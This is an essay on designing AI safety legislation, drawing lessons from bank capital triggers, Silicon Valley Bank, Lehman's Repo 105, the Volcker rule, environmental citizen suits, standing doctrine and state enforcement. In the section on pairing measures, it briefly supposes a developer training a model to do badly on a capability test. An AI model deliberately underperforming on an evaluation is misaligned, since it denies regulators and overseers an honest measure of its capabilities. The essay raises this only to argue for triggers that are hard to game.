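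Emissions trading would not work for AI safety tests. A ton of sulphur dioxide from one plant does roughly the same damage as a ton from another nearby, so it makes sense to let one owner pay the other to clean up. But if one developer skips its safety tests, another developer's extra testing doesn't make the first model safer.

Hammer clauses carry over to AI quite well, because they put pressure on the agency and don't require anyone to measure risk. The hard part is choosing the consequence. Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to issue testing rules for frontier models within 18 months and banned new releases if it failed. Developers would press hard for the rules, but so much money would depend on new models that a President would face great pressure to ignore the ban, and might welcome the excuse to call the whole law unworkable. If the consequence were as mild as the soft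 hammer of 1988, companies might prefer it to the rules and lobby for delay.

A workable fallback would be unpleasant for developers but still allow them to operate. For example, if the department missed its deadline, each developer might have to give its full test results to an outside auditor before every release until the rules appeared. This would give developers a reason to want the rules and give the public some protection in the meantime. The statute would also need to specify minimum content for the rules, as the 1984 amendments did, because an unwilling department could otherwise meet the deadline with rules that required nothing.

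## Capital triggers, size thresholds and broad principles in financial regulation

A hammer clause puts pressure on an agency that has not written its rules. Banking regulators had rules but would not use them against failing firms, so Congress created prompt corrective action. It requires regulators to take specified measures when a bank's capital falls below specified levels.

### Prompt corrective action

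In the 1980s hundreds of American savings institutions were insolvent but still open. They had funded long fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits, and they lost heavily when interest rates rose around 1980. Closing them would have exhausted the fund that insured their deposits, so regulators lowered the capital requirements and hoped for a recovery. Owners who had no capital left to lose then made risky investments with insured deposits. The clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

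Regulators were lenient with ordinary banks too. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed what had reduced it. Regulators could choose from many enforcement actions but preferred to work informally with the banks. In 37 cases, GAO thought they could and should have acted more forcefully. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices.

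Later that year Congress adopted the tripwire idea but built it mainly around capital. A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under the new section 38 of the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, regulators "shall" take prompt corrective action to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the fund.

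The section sorts banks into five categories. During the 2008 crisis these were the numbers:

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
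| Undercapitalized | Under 8 | Under 4 | Under 4 | Must file a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6 | Under 3 | Under 3 | Regulator must also do more, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less | | | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

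Tier 1 capital and tangible equity are narrower measures that consist mostly of shareholders' money. Risk-weighting counts a safe asset, such as a government bond, at less than its full value, so a bank with safe assets needs less capital. A bank must pass every test to count as adequately capitalized. A fast-growing bank with total capital of 9 per cent and Tier 1 capital of 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets would still be undercapitalized if its Tier 1 capital were only 3.5 per cent of all its assets. In 2015 regulators raised the risk-weighted Tier 1 thresholds and added a ratio based on common shares.

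Congress left most of the capital thresholds to the agencies. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines a significantly undercapitalized bank as one "significantly below the required minimum level", and the agencies decided what that meant. But Congress wrote the consequences into the statute, and it barred the agencies from setting the threshold for the lowest category below 2 per cent. Regulators must close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days unless the FDIC agrees to an alternative and they document why it would better serve the law's purpose. The FDIC has good reason to refuse, because it pays when banks fail.

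### The banks that failed after 2008

Few banks failed in the law's first decade and a half. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined what happened when many did. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

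All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process, with a median loss of 29.1 per cent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, but this difference could be due to chance.

This comparison is a little unfair to the law because both groups were subject to it. FDIC officials said banks often hold extra capital to stay well clear of the thresholds, so the law may have prevented failures that GAO could not count. Regulators also valued the 90-day limit. It gave state officials a reason to close a bank when they were under pressure to wait, which is a benefit for a legislature worried about political interference. It also gave buyers time to inspect the bank, and they offered more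 for it as a result.

On the law's own terms, though, the losses were terrible. If a regulator closes a bank whose capital is really worth 2 per cent of its assets, the insurance fund should lose almost nothing. A loss of 27.7 per cent implies that the typical failed bank was worth far less than its accounts showed. Weak enforcement of section 38 does not seem to explain the losses. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review involving the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, concluded that regulators had applied the process appropriately and that the problems were its reliance on capital and the speed of the collapse.

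### Why a late signal defeats a mandatory trigger

A bank's capital falls when it records a loss, which may be long after its borrowers get into trouble. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $92 million in deposits, so its capital is $8 million. A property slump will eventually cost it $12 million, but it records only $3 million of that loss each quarter.

| | Reported capital | Reported capital, % of assets | Capital if the bank had recognised the whole loss |
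|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | $8 million | 8.0 | n/a |
| After one quarter | $5 million | 5.2 | –$4 million |
| After two quarters | $2 million | 2.1 | –$4 million |

After one quarter the bank is already insolvent, but it still passes the 5 per cent test for a well-capitalized bank in the last capital column. The trigger operates after two quarters, when the law requires the bank to file a plan for raising capital. Few investors will put money into an insolvent bank. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after spending two quarters or less in the undercapitalized categories.

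Making the required action stricter would not help with this, because the duty to act begins too late. Regulators often had earlier warnings. Most of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. GAO found that bad loans, poor earnings, too few assets that could be sold quickly, and lending concentrated in one sector all predicted failure one to two years ahead. In early 2008 its model estimated a 20 per cent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without entering the process, against 3 per cent for healthy banks. But acting on such warnings was optional, and regulators often did nothing or waited until the last days.

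Congress had tried to prevent this with Section 39 of the same Act, which covered matters other than capital, such as management and loan quality. In 1994, however, Congress gave regulators much more freedom over when to use Section 39. By 2024 the FDIC had used it to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018, and the Federal Reserve had not used it for that purpose, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). In 2010 Congress ordered a separate early intervention system for large banks. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

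In 2011, GAO asked regulators to consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators set up a working group but decided not to recommend any to Congress. FDIC officials later conceded that such triggers would be useful and cost little, but objected that the factors behind one crisis might not matter in the next. The objection is serious, because capital reflects losses from any source, while the causes of bank failures vary. Commercial property caused many banks to fail after 2008, and interest rates caused others to fail in 2023. GAO's measure of concentration partly addresses this problem, because it rises when a bank lends too much to any one sector.

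### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

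Under accounting rules, a bank that says it will hold a bond until it matures can keep it on the books at roughly what it paid. Federal Reserve OIG (2023) put Silicon Valley Bank's unrecognised losses on these bonds at about $15.2 billion at the end of 2022, when its equity was $15.5 billion. If the bank had recognised those losses before any tax relief, it would have had about $0.3 billion of equity against some $194 billion of assets, or 0.15 per cent. The law requires regulators to close a bank when that ratio falls to 2 per cent. Yet the bank's reported ratios kept it classified as well capitalized until the day it failed.

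On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank. Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. The FDIC first estimated that the 2023 failure would cost its insurance fund $20 billion, and later lowered the estimate to $16.1 billion.

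Examiners had seen many of the problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar firms, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. Supervisors nevertheless rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement about its weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it. According to the review, supervisors relied too much on consensus and on gathering more evidence.

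The Federal Reserve's guidance on when to take stronger action was a standard. It listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number and seriousness of open findings, but did not specify how many findings should trigger action. Officials told GAO that this "principles-based" approach let examiners adapt to each bank. GAO replied that the lack of measurable criteria might have delayed action. At Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, the FDIC raised concerns about access to cash in 2018 but took its first enforcement action the day before the bank closed. The Federal Reserve accepted GAO's recommendation to write clearer criteria but, according to GAO, had not done so by November 2024.

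Silicon Valley Bank also shows how a firm can meet a limit by changing how it calculates its risk. Since 2017 the bank had on and off breached its own limit on how much it could lose if interest rates changed. In April 2022 managers changed the assumptions in the bank's model about how long customers would keep their deposits, which removed the breach but left the bank's bonds as risky as before.

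### The $50 billion line

A separate trigger determined how closely the Federal Reserve would regulate a bank. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 automatically subjected bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter rules on capital, access to cash, annual stress tests, and plans for an orderly failure. Like a compute threshold, the $50 billion threshold was a proxy, here for the damage that a bank's failure would do to the financial system. Banks responded to the threshold, and New York Community Bank spent years keeping its assets just below it.

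In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying enhanced prudential rules to $250 billion in assets and exempted banks below $100 billion from most of them. The Federal Reserve could still apply most of the rules to banks in between, but only if this would promote financial stability or the bank's own soundness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. Supporters argued that banks below $250 billion posed less risk to the system, according to the Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. But after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature failed, the government guaranteed all their deposits because it feared a general run on banks.

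The Federal Reserve used its discretion in 2019 to create four categories of large banks, based on total assets and several other indicators, such as foreign business and reliance on short-term borrowing. Silicon Valley Bank's parent fell into the category with the lightest rules, and long transition periods delayed even those. Its first Federal Reserve stress test would have been in 2024, rather than in 2020 as under the old rules.

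The old rules would also have required Silicon Valley Bank's parent to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money it would probably lose over 30 days of stress. The full requirement applied to firms with $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion of foreign exposure. The firm never reached the asset threshold but passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. The Federal Reserve calculated that its ratio was below the required 100 per cent at the end of every month from March 2022. The ratio was 73 per cent in September and 91 per cent in December, a shortfall of about $8 billion. A reduced version of the rule, which would have applied to the firm later in 2023, counts only 70 per cent of the expected outflow, and the firm would have passed it every month on the same data.

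If the firm had counted losses on bonds it was prepared to sell, as the old capital rules required, its main capital ratio would have fallen only from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent. Those rules would therefore still not have revealed the problem, while the liquidity rule would have revealed it a year early.

The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the 2018 law and the rules that followed had weakened regulation and made supervisors less assertive. It acknowledged that the firm might have behaved differently under the old rules, for instance by keeping its foreign business below $10 billion. The law firm Davis Polk disputes the emphasis on the 2018 changes. It regards the review as a rushed self-assessment and gives more weight to the inspector general's more independent report, whose three findings mostly concern how supervisors did their jobs. Supervisors had enough evidence and power to act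 without the old rules, but they and depositors would have found a published failure of the liquidity ratio much harder to overlook.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, complied with a bright-line rule to mislead people who relied on it. Investors and rating agencies watched the bank's net leverage, which is its assets (after some exclusions) divided by its tangible equity. A lower ratio suggested a safer firm.

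Banks often raise cash through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they hand over bonds and promise to buy them back a few days later. This is in effect a loan secured by the bonds, so the bonds normally stay on the borrower's balance sheet. American accounting rules, however, allowed the borrower to treat the deal as a sale if it received too little cash to buy equivalent bonds elsewhere. Under the guidance, deals with $98 to $102 of bonds for each $100 of cash were clearly loans. Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for each $100 and recorded a sale.

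Just before the end of each quarter, Lehman "sold" bonds in this way and used the cash to pay off other debts, so that both its assets and its debts fell. A few days into the new quarter it borrowed money and took the bonds back. Anton Valukas, the examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed, found that these deals had removed about $50 billion at the end of May 2008. Lehman reported net assets of about $328 billion on equity of $27.2 billion:

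328 / 27.2 = 12.1.

With the missing $50 billion, the figure would have been

378 / 27.2 = 13.9.

Lehman's Repo 105 deals changed nothing about its business. Lehman paid more for them than for ordinary repos, and its bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, found that their purpose was to improve the balance sheet. Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it ran them through London, relying on an opinion under English law.

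A broader principle would have dealt with this more easily. Under international accounting standards, the treatment depends on whether the seller still bears substantially all the risks and rewards of owning the bonds, and Lehman did. But American law also imposed broad duties, including one not to mislead investors, and nobody applied them to these deals before the firm collapsed. In 2011 the American accounting board dropped the collateral test.

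### The Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock

Britain tried relying more heavily on principles. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks there until 2013, had eleven principles for all firms, including that a firm "must maintain adequate financial resources". From about 2005 the FSA promoted "principles-based regulation", under which it would specify outcomes and let managers decide how to achieve them. It wanted to rely less on detailed rules, though its handbook still contained thousands of pages of them.

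Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in Newcastle, grew from £15.8 billion in assets at the end of 1997 to £101 billion at the end of 2006. Ordinary customers' deposits fell from about 63 per cent of its funding to 22 per cent, and it raised most of the rest in financial markets. Its mortgages were mostly sound and its official capital ratios were good. In June 2007 the FSA allowed it to use its own risk models, which would reduce the capital it had to hold, and in July the bank announced a 30 per cent increase in its interim dividend. The markets it borrowed from froze on 9 August. News of emergency support from the Bank of England in September started the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century, and the government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

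The bank's funding is hard to call "adequate" in hindsight, but the principle had not led anyone at the FSA to challenge it in time. An internal FSA audit in 2008 found that supervisors had scheduled full assessments of the bank three years apart and had drawn up no programme for reducing its risks. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

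That line understates the regulator's share of the blame. Northern Rock's managers probably believed in their business model, and the FSA could have told them that it disagreed. The episode also doesn't show that precise capital rules would have worked better, because the bank met the ones it had. Its weakness, like Silicon Valley Bank's, was in its funding.

### The dog and the frisbee

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in their 2012 speech "The Dog and the Frisbee" that regulators should respond to a complicated financial system with simpler rules. The title refers to the way a dog can catch a frisbee, which is a hard problem in physics, by running so that the frisbee stays at a constant angle to its gaze.

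The Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. The first version had five risk weights. Later versions let large banks calculate their own risk weights, and Haldane and Madouros estimated that a big bank might need several million parameters to do so, often fitted to data covering less than one full crisis cycle.

A simple leverage ratio ignores risk weights. A bank with $4 of capital and $100 of assets with an average risk weight of 25 per cent has a risk-weighted ratio of 4 / 25 = 16 per cent and a leverage ratio of 4 / 100 = 4 per cent. Haldane and Madouros compared how well the two ratios predicted failure among about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 failed or needed government help. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the failed and surviving banks, but leverage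 ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average among the failed banks, a statistically significant difference.

In a sample of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the result reversed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor at the usual levels. One explanation is that risk weights work better for simple banks. The other is that American banks were already subject to a leverage ratio, so some had moved into riskier assets whose extra risk the ratio did not measure.

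Haldane and Madouros tried to separate these explanations by comparing models that used five indicators of a bank's health with models that used only one. They fitted each model to a random sample of the American banks, used it to predict failures among the rest, and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than every one-indicator model, and worse than assuming the average failure rate. With 1,000 banks, it did better than assuming the average but still worse than a model that used only a liquidity indicator. This supports their case for simplicity where data are scarce, but it supports the leverage ratio less strongly because it does not rule out the second explanation.

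The most obvious objection to a leverage ratio is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. Under a leverage ratio, $100 of risky loans needs no more capital than $100 of government bonds, so a bank that wants higher profits will choose the loans. Most of the global banks in the main test were not under a binding leverage ratio, which may be why the ratio was still informative. Haldane and Madouros accept the problem and propose giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio equal weight, so that a bank that manipulates one is still constrained by the other.

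The BSA, the trade body for British building societies, thought even this went too far. It wanted supervisors to use the leverage ratio as a cross-check that prompts questions, alongside their own judgement, rather than as a parallel requirement. Its members mainly make low-risk mortgages, so they have the most to lose from a ratio that ignores risk, but that does not make them wrong. Haldane later softened his criticism, telling American Banker (*U.K.'s Haldane*) that the 2010 accord had improved the definition of capital but made little progress on risk weights.

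Haldane and Madouros also wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors, who would use a shorter rulebook and more judgement. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of room for judgement and used it to delay action. The simple rules in the speech look like a better model for a distrustful legislature than the supervisory discretion it recommends alongside them.

### The Volcker rule

Haldane and Madouros cite the Volcker rule as an example of the return to limits on quantity. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks with insured deposits from proprietary trading, which means betting their own money on markets. Congress wrote the ban into the Dodd-Frank Act in about ten pages.

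The Volcker Rule's ban on proprietary trading was simple, but Congress also let banks hedge their risks and hold securities to trade with customers. A bank might buy the same bonds because it expects the price to rise or because a customer may want them tomorrow, and the purchase looks the same either way. The statute separated the two with a standard, allowing trading that did not exceed the "reasonably expected near term demands" of customers. Five agencies had to turn this into a regulation. Their 2011 proposal was 298 pages long, and the final version of December 2013 was nearly a thousand, most of it explanation. Volcker told the *New York Times* in 2011 that he would have preferred a four-page bill that made chief executives responsible for compliance.

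The agencies also tried a bright line, presuming that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary trading. Banks complained that this covered ordinary business, and in 2019 the agencies reversed the presumption. A short statute can therefore be misleading, because if its central distinction depends on a company's intentions, someone will have to write detailed rules later, with the affected companies closely involved. An AI bill that banned "dangerous" releases but allowed "legitimate research" would probably need the same kind of rulemaking.

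### Pairing measures in an AI statute

Prompt corrective action already used several ratios, but Silicon Valley Bank passed them all because they relied on the same accounts. The bank would have failed the liquidity ratio, which measures something different. A second measure helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compute threshold and a capability test each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly catch 10 per cent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, combining them gives:

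| The law acts if | Dangerous models missed | Safe models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One measure, used alone, is over its limit | 30% | 10% |
| Either measure is over its limit | 9% | 19% |
| Both measures are over their limits | 51% | 1% |

The better combination depends on the duty. A duty that costs little, such as letting an outside expert examine the model, can apply when either measure is over its limit. A delay in release, which might cost a company a great deal, is easier to justify when both are over. The gain from combining measures shrinks, and may vanish, if their errors are not independent. Compute and spending, for example, would both miss a small team that adapts someone else's open model.

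Compute thresholds and capability tests are a better pair because each covers a weakness in the other. Better training methods undermine a compute threshold but not a test, and a developer that trains a model to do badly on a test does not reduce the compute it used. Reports of serious incidents are the closest AI equivalent to bank capital. They are hard to dispute, but a law that acts only after a model has helped cause a disaster will act too late. A statute can use incidents as a backstop and count near misses as well as deaths.

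Each trigger also needs a required action that can still do some good at that point. A drafter could add this to the invented Act:

> If a model exceeds the compute threshold or the limit on a listed capability test, the company shall give an outside examiner access to the model within 30 days. If the model exceeds both, the company shall not release it until 60 days after publishing the examiner's findings. The Secretary may shorten the 60-day period only with the written agreement of the Secretary of Homeland Security, and shall publish the reasons.

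The delay applies automatically, and an exception needs two signatures, as it does when a regulator wants to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open. The AI version is weaker than the banking rule because no department pays for an AI disaster the way the FDIC pays for a bank failure, and because both Secretaries answer to the same President. The test list is another weak point, because if the Secretary lists no tests, only the compute threshold applies. Congress could name a first set of tests in the statute and keep them in force until the Secretary replaces them.

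## Enforcement by states, private plaintiffs, whistleblowers and auditors

For a statute to work when the President opposes it, someone outside the federal executive must be able to sue over violations, or at least expose them. Congress has given such powers to state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and paid informants, and it has made companies hire outside auditors.

States, private plaintiffs, whistleblowers and auditors need precise duties more than an expert agency does. An agency with engineers can demand a company's files, question its staff and then argue about what "reasonable care" required. A private plaintiff in federal court usually has to describe facts that make a violation plausible before the judge will order the company to hand over anything. The facts about whether a company took reasonable care are inside the company, but if the duty is to publish a test report within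 30 days, the plaintiff can check the company's website for the report.

### Citizen suits

The Clean Air Act of 1970 contained the first environmental citizen-suit clause, and later pollution statutes copied it. The act now lets any person sue a company that is breaking an emission limit or has broken one repeatedly, or sue EPA's administrator for failing to perform a duty that is "not discretionary". The plaintiff must give 60 days' notice, and cannot sue a company that the federal or state government is already "diligently prosecuting" in court. A judge can order the company to comply and impose penalties. The penalties go to a federal fund, apart from up to $100,000 for environmental projects, and a successful plaintiff can collect at most legal costs.

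Whether citizens can sue an agency often depends on how the statute words the agency's duty. According to Rouse's *Holding the EPA Accountable* (2018), some judges think "shall" is enough to create a duty that citizens can enforce, while others also look for a specific date in the same provision. Drafters can avoid the dispute by always including the date. Even then, a successful plaintiff gets only a schedule for the agency to act. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014) found that EPA issued nine major rules in five years after settling seven such suits, and that none of the settlements determined what a rule would say.

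Citizen suits against companies are rarer than their supporters and critics suggest. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) used Justice Department records of cases from 2001 to 2016 and found that only 18 per cent were enforcement actions against private entities. Under the Clean Water Act, about 19,000 facilities had permits to discharge pollutants, state and federal officials took about 10,500 enforcement actions, and citizens filed 170 suits against private entities. An earlier study by Mark Ryan, also based on Justice Department data, counted 567 suits against non-federal defendants in ten years. The true number is therefore uncertain, but small on either count.

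The pattern of these suits supports the case for precision. More than 85 per cent of the third-party suits by environmental groups were under the Clean Water Act, which makes permit holders report their own discharges. A group can find violations just by comparing those reports with the limits in the permit. The Clean Air Act has a similar citizen-suit clause, but almost 90 per cent of the suits under it challenged regulations instead. The right to sue therefore seems to matter less than whether the statute forces companies to publish the evidence.

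Citizen suits are also slow, and plaintiffs often pay their own legal costs. Environmental groups recovered legal fees in only 17 per cent of the cases they litigated, though that figure comes mostly from suits against the government. Law360's *As EPA Backs Down Expect Enviros To Step Up Citizen Suits* (2025) describes a Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil in which an appeals court affirmed a $14.25 million penalty 14 years after environmental groups sued.

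Private groups would need far more money to replace a federal agency. Reilly (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that the federal government brought 16 lawsuits against polluters in 2025, down from 86 in 2017. Howard Learner, who runs an environmental law group, told Bloomberg Tax that such groups "have to pick" their spots (*Fears of EPA Enforcement Dip Spurs Groups to Act as Legal Hounds*, 2026). Limited funding might matter less in AI regulation because it involves so few companies. A single well-funded organisation could read every safety report that five developers publish.

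### The NAACP's suit against xAI

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI under the Clean Air Act. The NAACP alleges that xAI ran dozens of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits, to power a data centre across the state line in Memphis. According to Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*, the number of unpermitted turbines rose from 27 to 57 after the plaintiffs gave notice. These figures come from the plaintiffs' side, as Earthjustice represents the NAACP.

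In June the Justice Department asked the judge to let it join the case and then dismiss it permanently. Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* calls this the first time the United States had intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the judge must dismiss it. The department mainly argued that the Constitution lets only the executive make enforcement decisions, so its choice not to enforce binds everyone else. It also cited national security, because the data centre supports xAI's model Grok. However, the statute blocks a citizen suit only when a government is itself prosecuting the company, and Harvard EELP notes that the department barely explained how that clause could cover a government that is taking no action.

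Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but refused to let it end the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department has the power to end the suit, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and held that the citizen-suit clause does not violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President.

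That is one trial judge's opinion, and higher courts may disagree. Justice Kennedy wrote in 2000 that citizen suits raised "difficult and fundamental" questions about executive power. Richard Lazarus, the critic of distrustful environmental statutes, told Fortune (2026) that specialists had waited 26 years for somebody to make that argument. If the Justice Department eventually wins, a President who dislikes an AI statute could refuse to enforce it and stop private plaintiffs from enforcing it too.

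### Standing to sue over a skipped audit

Even if citizen suits survive, plaintiffs need standing, and three Supreme Court decisions show how hard it would be to establish in an AI case. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged a regulation that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two members had been to Egypt and Sri Lanka to look for endangered animals and hoped to return, but neither had definite plans. The Court held that they had no concrete injury, although the statute let "any person" sue. It reasoned that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a personal right.

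The Supreme Court was more generous to plaintiffs in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). A company had exceeded its limit for discharging mercury into a South Carolina river 489 times, but the trial judge found no proof that this had damaged the river. The Court held that standing requires injury to the plaintiff, not to the environment. Neighbours who had stopped fishing and swimming there out of reasonable concern about the pollution had standing, and penalties would help them by deterring further violations, even though the government kept the money.

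The third case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned a credit bureau that wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses and kept those on another 6,332 in its files. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the first group could claim damages. A risk of harm that never occurs does not justify damages, but someone who faces a serious and imminent risk may still ask a court to prevent the harm.

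Suppose the invented Act required an outside audit before release and let any person sue, and a developer skipped the audit. Suppose also that this raised the chance of a disaster killing a million Americans by 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is

1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 deaths.

Spread over 340 million people, that is a risk of about 1 in 3.4 million for each person. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because its members faced an extra lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges could infer that two to four of them would get cancer. For the AI audit, the same calculation with 500,000 members gives an expected 0.15 members affected (500,000 / 3,400,000).

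The AI plaintiffs are in a worse position than this number suggests. Ozone loss would cause skin cancer in a few people every year, so some member would almost certainly be a victim. An AI disaster would kill either a great many people or, far more probably, nobody. A judge would also doubt the figure of 1 in 10,000, which no one can measure. A member of the public would therefore almost certainly lose, even though 100 expected deaths is a larger harm than those in many cases that courts hear every day.

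A rival that paid for its own audit might show a different injury, that it lost sales to a developer that released early, but rivals may prefer that nobody audits. Being denied information is a better basis for standing. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because they could not get information that they believed the law required a lobbying group to disclose. If an AI statute requires the audit report to be public, a researcher or hospital that needs the report but cannot get it could claim a similar injury. Since *TransUnion*, some lower courts also ask what harm the missing information caused, so a plaintiff who wanted the report for a particular decision would have a much better chance than one who was merely curious.

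### State courts and bounties

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints and similar data. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass. Nobody had stolen or misused the print, but the Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation was enough to sue. An AI developer that failed to publish a report could face the same kind of suit under a state law. It could not easily move the case to federal court, because a federal judge who found no standing would normally have to send it back to state court.

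Congress can also pay people to sue on the government's behalf. The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the United States. A company found liable owes three times the loss plus penalties, and the private plaintiff, called a relator, generally keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that relators have standing even if they were not injured themselves, because Congress has in effect assigned them part of the government's claim.

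An AI company that sells to the government and falsely certifies that it has completed a safety audit might already be liable under this Act. Congress could extend the idea to companies that sell it nothing:

> A company that misses the date for publishing its audit report owes the United States $1 million for each day of delay. If neither the Attorney General nor a state has sued within 60 days of the missed date, any person may sue for the penalty on behalf of the United States and keep one quarter of it.

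This could give an outsider a reason to sue and a good argument for standing, provided that courts treat a penalty for late publication like a claim for fraud. The penalty would also have to be a fixed sum for an obvious breach, because few lawyers would risk years of unpaid work on a claim that a developer's safeguards were inadequate.

Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act also face a serious constitutional threat. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that relators, the whistleblowers who bring these suits, exercise so much executive power that the President must appoint them as officers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2026, reasoning that relators hold no continuing office because their role ends with the case. The court sent two other constitutional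 arguments back to the trial judge without deciding them. Every appeals court that has considered the question has upheld the Act, but three Supreme Court justices have said that the Court should consider it.

One of the better arguments that the False Claims Act is constitutional is that the government keeps control of the suits. In a 2023 case, the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department can join a relator's suit late and then have it dismissed in nearly all circumstances. A legislature that distrusts the Justice Department would want to remove that power, but each limit on dismissal would make such a clause more likely to be unconstitutional as well as more useful against an unwilling executive.

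| Who sues over the missing audit | Injury | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, federal court | Slightly higher risk of a disaster | No standing |
| Researcher who needed the report, federal court | Lack of information | Arguable |
| Rival developer, federal court | Lost sales | Possible, if it can prove them |
| Bounty plaintiff, federal court | The government's own claim | Probably standing, but open to attack under Article II |
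| Private plaintiff, state court | Depends on the state | Possible in states like Illinois |
| State attorney general, state court | None needed under state law | Can sue unless federal law preempts |

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general are the strongest alternative to a federal agency because they have public money, can demand documents, and do not need to show a personal injury when they enforce their own state's law. They can also enforce federal law if Congress allows it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is a good model. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and let state attorneys general sue most companies for violating the Act's consumer protections or the CFPB's regulations, though against national banks they can enforce only the regulations. A state normally has to notify the CFPB before suing. The CFPB can join the case, but the statute does not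 let it block the case.

Congress's precaution proved useful in 2025, when the Trump administration halted most of the CFPB's work. In February, the bureau dropped a lawsuit accusing Capital One of misleading savers about their interest rates. In May, New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts.

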